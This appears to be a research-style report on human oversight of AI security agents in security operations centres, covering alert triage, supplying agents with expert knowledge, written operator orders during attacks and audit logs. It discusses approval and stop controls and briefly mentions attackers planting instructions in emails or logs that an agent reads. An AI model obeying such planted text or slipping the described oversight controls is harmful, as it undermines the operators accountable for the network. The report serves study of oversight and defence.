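# Human Oversight of AI Security Agents: Intervention, Expert Knowledge and Audit Logs

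## What AI security agents do and where people can step in

An AI security agent is software that uses a language model to investigate suspicious events on an organisation's computers and lets the model choose each next step. Some agents only report what they find, while others change the network, for example by cutting off a machine or locking an account. Agents take over work that people did by hand, but those people remain accountable for the result. Human oversight includes directing an agent, restraining it and checking afterwards what it did.

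### The security operations centre and its alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a common division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do triage, deciding whether an alert is a real attack and how urgent it is. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders who triggered no alert. The central tool is a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when a pattern matches a rule. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual laptops and servers more closely.

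People who write detection rules prefer false alarms to missed attacks, so the rules fire often, and nearly always on something harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a filter that caught every real attack and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless alerts would still pass on about 100 false alerts for each real one. Analysts facing such odds start to skim by severity or suppress whole classes of alert. Ndichu and colleagues define the resulting alert fatigue as a state in which any of three quantities exceeds what the site can tolerate: the rate of false positives, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

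The share of alerts that go uninvestigated is hard to establish because most of the figures come from firms that sell a remedy. *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (Crogl, 2026) reports a survey of 649 practitioners, which the Ponemon Institute conducted for the vendor Crogl. It found that the average organisation receives 4,330 alerts a day and investigates 37% of them. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 people for the vendor Prophet Security, in which the median was roughly 100 alerts a day and the average organisation left 28% uninvestigated. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites an estimate from a third vendor, Dropzone AI, that 55% go uninvestigated. The estimates probably vary this much because they use different definitions of an alert and of an investigation.

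The other argument for automation is delay. In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waits 55 minutes on average (median 23) before an analyst picks it up, and a thorough investigation then takes about 75 minutes (median 45). For comparison, Kohgadai cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reports that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine they enter.

### From fixed scripts to agents

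SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. They usually use SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which runs prewritten scripts called playbooks. A playbook for an unknown outside server might look up its address in a list of malicious addresses, block it if it is listed, and otherwise open a ticket for an analyst. Playbooks are easy to check because the same input always leads to the same steps, but they are of little use in cases their writers didn't foresee.

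An AI security agent chooses its steps as it works. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes a cycle in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, carries it out and reasons over the result. In the ReAct loop, a well-known form of this cycle, the model writes its reasoning in ordinary text, takes an action such as a log search, reads the result and reasons again. Everything written or retrieved so far goes into the model's input for the next turn, so an early finding can redirect the whole investigation. An operator can add text to that input, but so can an attacker who plants it in an email or log that the agent will read. A reviewer can read the written reasoning afterwards.

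### One alert from start to finish

In an invented case, EDR software raises an alert about a payroll officer's laptop at ten past two on the last working day of the month. The laptop is contacting a server every sixty seconds, and no machine in the company had contacted that server before. Malware often contacts its operator's server at regular intervals like this, but many legitimate programs also contact servers this way.

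The agent begins by gathering evidence. In its written reasoning, it notes the regular interval and the unfamiliar address, and concludes that it needs to know which program is responsible. It queries the EDR software and finds a program that appeared on the laptop that morning and has no publisher's signature. It then looks up the server and finds that its domain was registered three weeks ago and that it is not on any list of malicious addresses. The agent searches the SIEM and finds no other machine in contact with the server. In the mail logs, it finds that the payroll officer received a download link the evening before from a sender outside the company.

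The agent then rates the event a probable attack and urgent. It could be wrong, because the finance department has just bought a payroll package from a small supplier, and the package's updater would leave exactly these traces. If the program is that harmless updater, the agent's verdict is a false positive, and the staff may not get paid on time. Clearing the program would be a false negative if it is malware, and the intruder would keep access to the laptop.

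The agent then turns to containment actions, which limit an attack but cause some disruption for users. Here it could isolate the laptop, block the server's address at the firewall, disable the payroll officer's account, or do all three.

Recovery takes the longest. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* splits the response into six conditions, each either met or unmet: the defenders have contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored the service. The paper works through a recorded incident much like the laptop's, in which a server infected with ransomware kept connecting to an outside address. The plan is to unplug the server and block the address, then search the network's traffic for other machines making the same connection. The defenders then copy the hard disk bit for bit, wipe it, move the servers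 off Windows XP, and restore the data from a backup before reconnecting the machine and monitoring it. The order matters because wiping the disk before copying it would destroy the evidence.

Agents differ in how far along this chain their permissions reach. Some only give a verdict and advise, while others have the credentials to isolate machines and lock accounts. Nie and colleagues point out that summarising alerts carries different risks from changing access rules. In the laptop example, a false alarm from an agent that only advises wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while the same error from an agent that can isolate machines stops the payroll. A missed attack does harm in both cases. *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026), by the vendor Dropzone AI, describes this as the worst failure an agent can have. An agent that only advises is therefore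 safe only if someone also checks some of the alerts it has dismissed.

### The earlier approach: agents trained in simulators

Before language models, research on automated defence relied largely on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in a simulator. In each round, the agent receives the state of the network as a list of numbers and picks an action, and the simulator returns a new state and a reward. Over many rounds, training shifts the agent towards actions that earn the highest total reward. A trained RL agent is fast because it makes each decision with one short calculation, without writing out its reasoning.

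CybORG, built by Australian defence researchers, and Yawning Titan, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, are two such simulators. In each, a simulated attacker takes over machines on a model network while the defender responds turn by turn. The score typically falls when the attacker holds machines and when the defender takes disruptive measures. A higher score is good evidence that one defender beats another on that network, against that attacker, with harm scored that way. It is weak evidence about a real company, where the equipment and intruders differ and nobody has agreed how much weight to give harms such as an hour without payroll.

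Gao and colleagues name two drawbacks of the RL approach. Somebody has to build the simulator by hand, and the logs are reduced to compact numbers that lose most of their meaning. In the laptop alert, the sender's name, the program's name and the domain's registration date might all be reduced to a single digit for "suspicious connection". This compression also makes an RL agent hard to instruct. It can't take an instruction like "Leave the payroll machines alone until five" as input, so an engineer must change the scoring and retrain the agent, or add a separate filter on its actions. The agent is just as hard to question, because it outputs only an action, without a reason.

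A language model takes instructions and gives reasons in words, but it has weaknesses of its own. Gao and colleagues list hallucination, here meaning a response action that looks plausible and does not fit the case, and a tendency to lose track of earlier findings as new ones pile up. Their remedy borrows planning from RL. They gave a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, extra training on 50,000 examples drawn from security incidents. At each step the model proposes several actions and simulates how the recovery would run after each, and the system adopts the action with the shortest expected total time. If the next real alerts differ from the predicted ones, the system revises its guess about the attacker's tactics and plans again. The quantity it minimises is

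J = Σ c(sₜ, aₜ),

where c is the number of minutes that action a takes when the recovery has reached state s. On recorded incidents the plans led to recovery up to 23% faster than those of leading general-purpose models. The sum contains minutes of response work and nothing else, so an interrupted payroll run weighs nothing unless a person puts it in. Other designs join the two kinds of agent, as CyberOps-Bots does by placing a language model above a group of RL agents.

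### Where a person can act

People can give the agent knowledge and set limits on it before any alert arrives. A one-line note that finance is installing a new payroll package, with the supplier's name and the address of its update server, could have changed the verdict on the laptop. As a limit, the SOC might allow the agent to block outside addresses at any time but forbid it to isolate payroll machines in the last two working days of a month.

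During the response, a person can approve an action, give an order or stop the agent. The agent might propose isolating the laptop and wait while the duty analyst phones the payroll officer to ask about the download. Or the analyst might write an instruction to keep the laptop online until five and block only the server. If the agent has already isolated the laptop and this turns out to be a mistake, the analyst can stop the agent and reconnect the laptop.

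Practitioners call the two main arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop." With a human in the loop, a person must approve before the agent acts, so the laptop keeps communicating with the server while the agent waits. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. The payroll officer then loses the connection at once, and the analyst works out afterwards whether that was right. Reversal works as a safeguard for isolation, because an analyst can lift the isolation with a command, but it doesn't help if the agent has wiped the disk.

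After the response, reviewers can read the log to check whether the program and download link the agent named were in the evidence, who approved the isolation, and whether the agent considered an innocent explanation. What they learn can go into the notes the agent receives before the next alert.

Vendors make large promises about this last point. In an article contributed to The Hacker News (2026), the vendor Conifers says that an agent fit for a SOC offers "a defensible reasoning trace for every action" and gains autonomy in stages as analysts come to trust it. Nie and colleagues were much less optimistic after reviewing the research literature. They found that the field has learned to build agents that act, but that limits on the agents' authority and ways to audit their behaviour lag behind. Their evidence comes from published research, and commercial products may do better, but a vendor's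 description of its own product cannot establish that.

### How far SOCs have adopted agents

The least partial figures come from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, although vendors sponsor its surveys too. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools and 36% have made them part of a defined workflow, so more than half of the users work with AI outside a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which covers a broader group of security teams, found that 78% use AI. Of those users, 27% called their deployment mature and 7%, or about 5% of all respondents, called it fully autonomous. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, and SANS Institute (2026) lists fourteen sponsors for that survey, Google and Microsoft among them.

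Most of this AI is not an agent in the sense used here. Dropzone AI cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that stand-alone SOC agents have reached 1% to 5% of their market, compared with 20% to 50% for assistants built into existing security products. Gartner adds that many features sold as agents are really assistants. That may explain why 67% of respondents to a survey by another vendor, Darktrace, said their organisation already used "agentic AI" (*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Darktrace suspects that some of them misidentified what they had.

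The vendor surveys differ less on AI autonomy than they first appear to. Darktrace found that 14% of respondents let AI take some actions alone, 70% required a person's approval and 13% accepted only recommendations. Among chief security officers, 18% reported independent action, compared with only 9% of threat analysts, who work with the tools. In Kohgadai's survey, 30% let AI take low-risk actions alone and another 13% also allowed medium-risk ones, while 44% had a person carry out the AI's recommendations and 13% limited it to read-only use. If those shares refer to the 40% of organisations already running AI in the SOC, as the figures reported alongside them do, then about 17% of the whole sample allow some unapproved action, close to Darktrace's 14%. None of Kohgadai's respondents granted full autonomy, and 57% had a person review every verdict before closing the alert.

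## Giving the agent expert knowledge in advance

A general-purpose language model contains a lot of public knowledge about malware and networks, but nothing about the payroll package a particular company has just bought or which alerts its analysts always close. Prior-knowledge injection means supplying an agent with this kind of expert or local knowledge. Operators can put it in text that the agent reads with every alert, in documents that the agent looks up, or in rules that software derives from analysts' past decisions. Engineers can also train the agent on it. The choice affects how fast the agent can use the knowledge and how easily people can check or remove it.

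### Standing prompts and context files

The simplest way to give an agent expert knowledge in advance is a standing prompt, which the agent's software puts at the start of the model's input every time the agent runs. Operators often keep this text in a context file, which anyone with write access can change in an ordinary editor. The prompt might include the agent's task, the limits on its actions and some facts about the site.

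CyberOps-Bots, the system that places a language model above a group of RL agents, gives the model a long description of the network (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework*). The description covers whether outsiders can reach each section, which known vulnerabilities its machines have, and how quickly its services must return after an outage. The software adds live figures, such as the number of compromised machines and the distance from the nearest one to a high-value machine. The model used about 1,640 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step on a simulated network of 30 machines, and 3,620 on one of 450.

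An edit to a standing prompt, including a deletion, takes effect the next time the software builds the input, although an investigation already under way may still contain the old text. However, the model reads the whole prompt on every alert, relevant or not, and may give parts of it the wrong weight. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a small model with 8 billion parameters. Despite explicit instructions, the model often put machines with "enterprise" in their names ahead of the more important operational server. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels such as "host1", the model favoured whichever machines came first in the list, so they sorted the list by importance. Operators would therefore do well to test a new line on some past alerts.

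### Retrieving playbooks and past incidents

A standing prompt cannot hold every playbook and past incident. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), operators keep these documents in a searchable library, and the agent receives only the passages that match the case. The software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the agent's query in the same way and fetches the closest matches. The library's maintainers can add, correct or delete documents, and a deleted document stops influencing the agent once it is removed from the index.

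In *AutoBnB-RAG*, Liu and Anwar (2025) measured what retrieval adds in a simulated investigation. They used Backdoors & Breaches, an incident-response card game, with copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, playing every role. One copy, the incident captain, draws four hidden cards that describe how an intruder got in, spread, took data out and kept access. Five defenders discuss the case and choose one investigative procedure per turn, such as a review of the firewall logs. They then roll a twenty-sided die, adding 3 for four of the procedures. A total of 11 or more reveals a hidden card if the procedure suits it. The team wins by revealing all four cards within ten turns. In the versions with retrieval, after a failed attempt the captain writes a search query and passes the three best-matching passages to the defenders.

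Liu and Anwar tested two libraries, one of 125 web pages, more than half of them from Wikipedia, and one of 100 invented incident reports in the style of news stories. They tried eight kinds of team, which differed in leadership and expertise, and each played 30 games under each condition. Overall, the teams won 27% of games without retrieval, 44% with the web pages and 54% with the incident reports. All eight did better with either library than without retrieval. Gains for individual teams ranged from 7 to 40 percentage points, but 7 points is a difference of two games in 30, so the ranking of the teams means little.

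The incident reports probably helped partly because they showed which procedures uncover which attacks in the game, an advantage that would not carry over to a SOC. Liu and Anwar generated the reports from the game's own cards, and although the test games used different combinations of cards, individual pairings of procedure and attack can recur. The web pages don't reveal these pairings, so their gain of 17 points is a better guide to how much expert knowledge would help in a SOC. Some of that gain may come from the extra pause for thought, since no team received irrelevant documents as a control. The dice also limit every score, so a team that always chose a suitable procedure, without any bonus, would still lose about one game in six.

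The length of the passages the software splits documents into may also matter. For one kind of team using the web pages, shortening the passages from 5,000 to 1,000 characters lowered the win rate from 50% to 33%. The incident reports worked about equally well at both lengths. Whether the software fetched one, three or five passages made almost no difference.

Liu and Anwar also turned three real breaches from June 2025 into games. In the one based on an attack on the clothing company The North Face, a search of the logs found nothing. The captain's query then retrieved material on credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other sites. The defenders examined the server next and found how the attackers had got in. The team won all three games, but each breach was played only once, with no comparison.

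An agent can also retrieve information from its own records. CyberOps-Bots stores the order in which attackers have taken over machines. When a compromised machine comes close to a high-value one, the software fetches the most similar earlier sequences and uses them to predict the next step. Without this memory, the share of healthy machines fell from 90% to 69%, and the average run, which ends when the defence fails or time runs out, fell from 99 steps to 67. No expert writes or reviews these entries, and they expire when they fall outside a fixed time window, whereas a note in a playbook library stays until somebody removes it.

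### Turning analysts' corrections into rules

Both routes depend on someone writing the knowledge down, but analysts often can't fully explain the standards they apply. Their decisions still reflect those standards. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) presents a system that infers triage rules from those decisions and tests it on alerts from a large company's SOC.

REFINE keeps its rules in a "skill", a structured document in ordinary language that contains core principles, a triage procedure, lessons from experience and edge cases. Each skill covers one type of alert. A language model drafts the skill from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate them. An agent then uses the draft to triage the same alerts, and the software compares the agent's verdicts with the analysts'.

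A disagreement changes the skill in several steps. The software picks a batch of five alerts, taking threats that the agent dismissed before harmless alerts that it escalated. A language model receives the agent's reasoning on each of them, with feedback on what was wrong and why, and rewrites the skill. Its instructions tell it not simply to lower a threshold. If analysts treated two similar-looking alerts differently, it must look for the feature that separates them and write that feature into the skill as a condition. The agent tries the new version on the batch, and the cycle repeats for up to three rounds. The software accepts a revision only if recall does not fall and either recall or accuracy rises. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the analysts', and recall is the share of threats that the agent escalates:

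Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives).

A version with perfect recall on its batch is then tested on all 100 alerts. At the end, REFINE selects the most accurate version among those with perfect recall on the full set. If there is none, every alert of that type goes to an analyst.

One run used 100 alerts about programs that try to read login credentials from the memory of a Windows computer. Eight were threats. The first draft escalated all eight, along with 44 harmless alerts. A revision allowed the agent to close an alert if the program showed four signs of being trusted local software. Accuracy rose from 56% to 86%, but the agent dismissed two of the threats. Later versions put the program's behaviour first and tested its identity by its publisher's signature and its location on the disk. The most accurate of them got 94 alerts right but missed one threat, a program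 with a valid signature and no other identifying information. The final version tightened the condition for trusting a program's identity so that this case goes to an analyst. It got 91 alerts right and missed no threats, and REFINE chose it over the more accurate version.

Chen and colleagues then tested the finished skills on 150 later alerts of each type. They compared REFINE with the same language model without a skill and with two general methods for improving an agent's instructions. The stronger of these two methods, ACE, accumulates rules from feedback and is designed to improve accuracy, with no fixed recall requirement. The table gives averages over three runs.

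| Alert type | Threats among 150 alerts | No skill: recall / accuracy | ACE: recall / accuracy | REFINE: recall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 66 | 0.98 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.63 |
| Suspicious process on a machine | 60 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| Credential theft | 19 | 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.54 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.98 |

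REFINE caught every threat in three of the four types but dismissed about 12 of the 60 threats among the process alerts, so perfect recall on past alerts doesn't guarantee perfect recall on later ones. The agent's caution also left analysts with more to review, since it closed only about a third of the harmless phishing alerts and just under half of the harmless credential alerts. Of the later harmless credential alerts, 88% came from programs absent from the earlier set, such as new security tools. The skill handled alerts from familiar programs well and sent many from unfamiliar programs to an analyst, which is safer than wrongly dismissing them.

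The perfect scores are based on few threats. Zero misses among 19 threats is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%, and zero among five is very weak evidence. The analysts' decisions are also the only measure of which alerts were real threats. If analysts wrongly dismissed an attack, REFINE counts it as harmless and may learn to close similar alerts. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the alerts or the decisions.

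Once a skill is in use, people check a sample of the alerts that the agent has closed. A single missed threat or a marked fall in accuracy triggers a rebuild. The rebuild uses only recent decisions, because old ones can be misleading. For example, an address that once called for escalation may be harmless after the firewall starts blocking it. Outdated rules therefore disappear without anyone having to find them. A skill is roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, short enough for operators to read and edit directly, whereas ACE's rule sets ran from 18,000 to 58,000. But a rebuild starts from a fresh draft, so a line added by hand would probably be lost unless the analysts' recent decisions supported it.

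### Building knowledge in by training

Training stores knowledge in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Gao and colleagues trained a language model on 50,000 incident examples. Other researchers use a language model to teach an RL agent. Without this help, the agent starts with random actions and may disrupt many healthy machines before it learns not to. The simulator's score is a poor training signal because it reflects the state of the whole network and gives little information about any one action.

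In *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026), the "expert" is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers contribute human knowledge by setting the prompt, the list of permitted answers and the size of the rewards. The RL agent trains in CybORG on two standard exercises, CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, each with a network of 13 machines. The software records a "hard state" whenever the attacker has newly compromised a machine. After 20 rounds of training, and every ten rounds after that, it sends the language model up to 20 recent hard states, starting with those where the score fell most and including at most three for any one machine. The prompt also lists earlier advice and how training went afterwards.

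The language model answers with one recommended action per machine, such as analysing it, removing the malicious program or restoring the machine from a clean copy. It never controls the defence. The RL agent chooses its own actions, and the software later goes back over the hard states and adds a small bonus where the agent's choice matches the advice:

r̃ₜ = rₜ + β · w(aₜ).

Here rₜ is the simulator's reward at step t, β is fixed at 0.01, and w(aₜ) is the weight of the action the agent took. The recommended action has a weight of 1. Restoring, removing and analysing have fallback weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and any other action earns no bonus. A bad recommendation can therefore add at most 0.01 to a single reward. After a set number of rounds, advice on a machine expires, and weak default bonuses for restoring and removing take its place. When training ends, the researchers discard the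 language model, and the RL agent works alone.

The table shows average scores after 300,000 training steps; scores closer to zero are better. The comparisons are PPO (the same RL algorithm without advice) and the best version of potential-based shaping, which adds λ[γΦ(oₜ₊₁) − Φ(oₜ)] to the reward. Φ is higher when the visible threat is lower, γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets the size of the adjustment.

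| Exercise and attacker | PPO alone | Potential-based shaping | Ask the Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, heads straight for the main server | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, sweeps the network | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, heads straight for the main server | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, sweeps the network | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

The advised agent's lead over PPO alone was usually larger early in training. After 100,000 steps on CAGE 2 with the direct attacker, the advised agent scored −61.3, compared with −89.7 for PPO alone.

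It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the language model's advice. A training round lasts 2,048 steps, so the first advice arrives after about 41,000 steps. On CAGE 1 with the direct attacker, the advised agent was already well ahead at 50,000 steps, with a score of −86.7 against −122.9. The default bonuses apply from the start, and after each consultation the software also gives a full bonus for restoring any newly compromised machine that the advice left out. A hand-written preference for restoring machines might account for part of the gain, and Martinez and colleagues did not test that preference by itself.

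Tholl and colleagues had earlier used a more forceful method on CAGE 2. Their teacher was the best of four small security models, though it earned only 45.5 points out of 100 on questions that they marked by hand. They combined two techniques. Action masking changes what the agent does during training by multiplying the probability of every action except the recommended one by a number below 1, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. An auxiliary loss changes what the agent learns. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, training minimises

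L = σ · L_RL + (1 − σ) · [−log π(a_teacher | s)],

where L_RL is the usual RL loss and π(a_teacher | s) is the probability that the agent gives to the teacher's action in state s. The second part shrinks as the agent comes to agree with the teacher. Over the first 64 episodes, σ and the masking number both rise to 1, and the teacher's influence ends.

This strong guidance made the agent overconfident. It gave its top action a probability of 99.96%, compared with 55% for an agent that had trained alone for 10,000 episodes, and its later learning was unstable. Tholl and colleagues then converted the teacher's answer into probabilities spread over several actions. The agent then started at an average reward of about 55 instead of 25 and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner than an unguided one. The final policies were about equally good, so the teacher mainly saved training time.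 Masking also makes a wrong recommendation more harmful than it is in Ask the Expert, because the agent has to carry it out.

A third design, LLM4Game, also adjusts rewards, but for several RL agents that allocate defensive resources in cloud storage. Peng and colleagues, who built it before CyberOps-Bots, explain that a language model produces "strategy vectors", lists of numbers that adjust the reward function as conditions change. They describe the injected knowledge as auditable, which would let a reviewer see what entered training. They did not include LLM4Game among the five methods they compared with CyberOps-Bots, so the comparison does not measure its benefit.

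### Readable text or trained weights

Martinez and colleagues discard the language model because it is slow and because they don't want to trust it during an attack. The delay can be modest. CyberOps-Bots, which uses a language model with 8 billion parameters, took 335 to 366 milliseconds per step, while methods that used only RL averaged 72 to 142. That difference hardly matters for an alert that would otherwise wait an hour for an analyst, though larger models usually take longer. Trust is the more important reason. An RL agent that reads only numbers can't mistake a sentence in an attacker's email for an instruction, and an intruder can't redirect it by editing a context file.

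Once an agent has been trained on expert advice, nobody can locate that advice inside it, because it has merged with everything else the agent learned. A log can show what advice was given, but not how it still affects the agent. In Ask the Expert, the agent stops receiving a bonus for following advice once the advice expires, but any habit the bonus has already formed can persist. To revoke such knowledge reliably, engineers have to retrain the agent and test it again. Training therefore suits knowledge that rarely changes, such as the general value of restoring a compromised server. Facts that change often, such as details of this term's students or this month's payroll, should be given to the agent as text.

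### One local fact in three forms

Suppose the analysts at a university know that students often run tunnelling software, which sends traffic through an encrypted connection to an outside server. Students use it to reach blocked sites or their home computers, but intruders also use it to hide their communications. Two invented alerts show how much the form of this knowledge matters. In the first, a student's laptop in a hall of residence opens a tunnel at eleven at night. In the second, the same program starts at three in the morning on a server in the admissions office, under the account of a student who works there.

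As a line in the standing prompt, the fact might read:

> Students here often run tunnelling software.

The agent would probably close the laptop alert, as the analysts would want. But it reads the same line when it investigates the server, and the account there belongs to a student. The line isn't limited to students' own devices, so the agent might accept it as an explanation and overlook a stolen account. The line also applies until somebody remembers to delete it.

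As a note in the retrieval library, it could take the form of a past case:

> 14 October 2026: A tunnelling alert came from a laptop in a hall of residence. The laptop was registered to a student, who confirmed using the program to reach a computer at home. We found no connections to university servers and no other alerts on the account, and closed the alert as harmless.

The agent sees this note only if its search finds it. For the laptop, the note suggests what to check before closing the alert. The search would probably return the note for the server too, but the agent would have to notice that the details there count against dismissing the alert, because the device is a university server and nobody has confirmed the use. If the alert gives only the program's brand name, the search may miss the note, and the laptop alert may go to an analyst unnecessarily.

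A scoped rule spells out where the fact applies. REFINE's instructions require any such exception to state its conditions, its exclusions and what takes priority when it conflicts with signs of an attack. With an owner and an expiry date added, the rule could be:

> Close a tunnelling alert if the device is registered to a student, is on the residence network and has made no unusual connections to university servers. Do not apply this rule to servers or staff devices. Escalate if the account has another open alert or there is any sign of stolen credentials. The duty lead owns this rule, which expires on 31 January 2027.

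Under this rule, the agent closes the laptop alert if its checks find nothing else. The rule excludes the server, so the agent can't use the rule to dismiss the server alert, whoever owns the account. From 1 February, a new alert about a student's laptop gets no special treatment until the duty lead renews the rule. The software should enforce that date by removing the rule from the agent's input, because the model may keep following an expired rule if it is still there.

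## Redirecting the agent with a written order during an attack

Knowledge supplied in advance can't settle every question an attack raises. Partway through, the people responsible for a network may decide that one service has to stay up even if that leaves others exposed, and they need a way to tell the agent. CyberOps-Bots is useful to study here because Peng and colleagues made the operator's order a formal part of each decision and measured the effect of one order.

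### How an order enters CyberOps-Bots

In CyberOps-Bots, the language model is the upper layer and acts as the planner. The lower layer has four kinds of RL agent, each limited to one or two kinds of action. Each agent works within the section of the network (subnet) that the planner assigns to it.

| RL agent | What it does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fortify | Patches vulnerabilities | Makes machines harder to compromise |
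| Purge | Resets machines to a clean copy and patches them | Removes the attacker |
| Block | Isolates machines | Keeps the attacker from valuable machines, at the cost of connections |
| Recover | Restores isolated machines | Brings services back |

At each time step t, the software represents the situation as

sₜ = {C, Gₜ, hₜ(n), qₜ(n), vulnₜ, HVN, Entry, Iₜᴴᵘᵐᵃⁿ}.

C is the written background on the network, and Gₜ is the map of its connections. For each machine n, hₜ(n) records whether an attacker has compromised it, qₜ(n) whether the defence has isolated it, and vulnₜ how vulnerable it is. HVN marks the high-value machines, and Entry marks those that outsiders can reach. Iₜᴴᵘᵐᵃⁿ is any text a security expert has typed, and is otherwise empty. It can contain background knowledge or urgent orders, and the notation doesn't distinguish between them.

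The planner doesn't read these symbols. A perception module adds the expert's text to the network description and live figures in the planner's prompt. One figure is the speed at which attackers are closing in on a high-value machine. Another shows how far the attacks concentrate on particular subnets:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of recent attacks that hit subnet i. H is zero when every attack hits the same subnet and highest when the attacks spread evenly. The planner therefore reads an order to protect the servers alongside evidence of whether anyone is attacking them.

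The planner also has two memories. Short-term memory holds its previous action, its previous observation and the current state. Long-term memory holds past attack sequences but no human orders. Read literally, these definitions mean that an order typed once could be lost after a step or two, because Iₜᴴᵘᵐᵃⁿ would be empty again and short-term memory goes back only one step. The software may repeat the order at every step, but Peng and colleagues don't specify how long an order lasts.

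After writing out its reasoning, the planner uses one of two tools. ExecuteAction(operation, n) carries out one action on one machine, such as isolating it. AssignAgent(φ, G′) sends an RL agent of type φ to subnet G′, where the agent picks its own actions. AssignAgent has no field for conditions, and the RL agents take numerical input, so they never receive the operator's written order. If the planner sends a Block agent to the server subnet, that agent may isolate a server the operator wanted online. The planner can follow the order only by choosing a different agent or using ExecuteAction itself.

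### One order over three time steps

By default, CyberOps-Bots protects high-value machines first and treats an outage as equally serious in every subnet. Peng and colleagues changed this with an order to "prioritize the availability of the server subnet" and recorded the planner's reasoning over three steps, T0 to T2.

At T0 there was no immediate threat, and the planner spent the time hardening the servers. In the simulator, an attack on a machine within the attacker's reach succeeds with probability

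P = min(RS² / (RS + 1 − vuln), 1),

where RS is the attacker's skill, from 0 to 1. Against an attacker with a skill of 0.8, lowering a machine's vulnerability from 0.8 to 0.2 would cut the chance of a successful attack from 64% to 40%.

At T1 the planner faced several threats at once. It prioritized keeping the servers running and accepted more risk in the other subnets. At T2 it predicted the attackers' path and isolated selected machines while resetting machines to clean copies and restoring service.

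This is a sensible reading of the order. A planner that took "availability" to mean "never isolate anything" could have let an attacker spread from one server to the next. But Peng and colleagues show no log from a comparable run without the order, so we can't tell from the log which steps the order caused. The planner might have hardened the servers in a quiet moment even without the order.

### How much the order changed

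Peng and colleagues also averaged the results over 1,000 decision steps. They count a machine as healthy if it is neither compromised nor isolated.

| Measure | With the order | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy machines in the server subnet | 91.07% | 84.83% |
| Healthy machines in the whole network | 90.36% | 89.72% |
| Mean episode length, in steps | 95.88 | 98.91 |

The server subnet has 30 machines, so the gain of 6.24 percentage points means about two more servers were healthy at any time. Peng and colleagues conclude that the order left the overall defence intact. The health of the whole network supports this conclusion, but episodes were three steps shorter on average, so the defence failed slightly sooner.

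These averages come from very few episodes. If the 1,000 steps cover all seven test scenarios together, they amount to about ten episodes, or one or two per scenario. A single episode that ended 30 steps early would then explain the whole difference in length. Peng and colleagues report no spread for any of the figures, so chance could account for some of the servers' gain too.

In three of the seven scenarios, the server subnet was the entire network, so the order could not favor servers over other subnets. The published averages pool all seven scenarios, so they don't show how the order affected the four larger networks. Two accounts are possible if each scenario counts equally. If the order raised server health by 6.24 points in every scenario, whole-network health would have risen by the same amount in the three server-only scenarios. For the overall average to rise by just 0.64 points,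 whole-network health would have had to fall by about 3.6 points in the larger networks, or roughly 5 machines out of 150 and 16 out of 450. If the order instead made no difference in the server-only scenarios, server health in the larger networks would have risen by about 11 points and whole-network health by about 1. An operator would want to know which account is right before giving such an order.

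The order was also easy to follow because it partly matched what the system already does, which is to favour high-value machines, including web and database servers. An order to give up the servers and save the research department's files would have tested obedience better. Peng and colleagues tried no such order and didn't reword the one they used, leaving the effect of wording to future work. No security staff took part. The planner was Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the experiment can't show whether a larger one would follow orders more closely. It does show that a general priority in plain language can shift the average outcome in a simulator in the intended direction.

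### Recording what the order changed

CyberOps-Bots also calculates the state the network should reach if the RL agents follow their trained policies, compares it with the state after a human intervenes, and logs the difference. For example, if the agents would have isolated four servers on their own but isolated only one after an order, the log would record a deviation of three servers.

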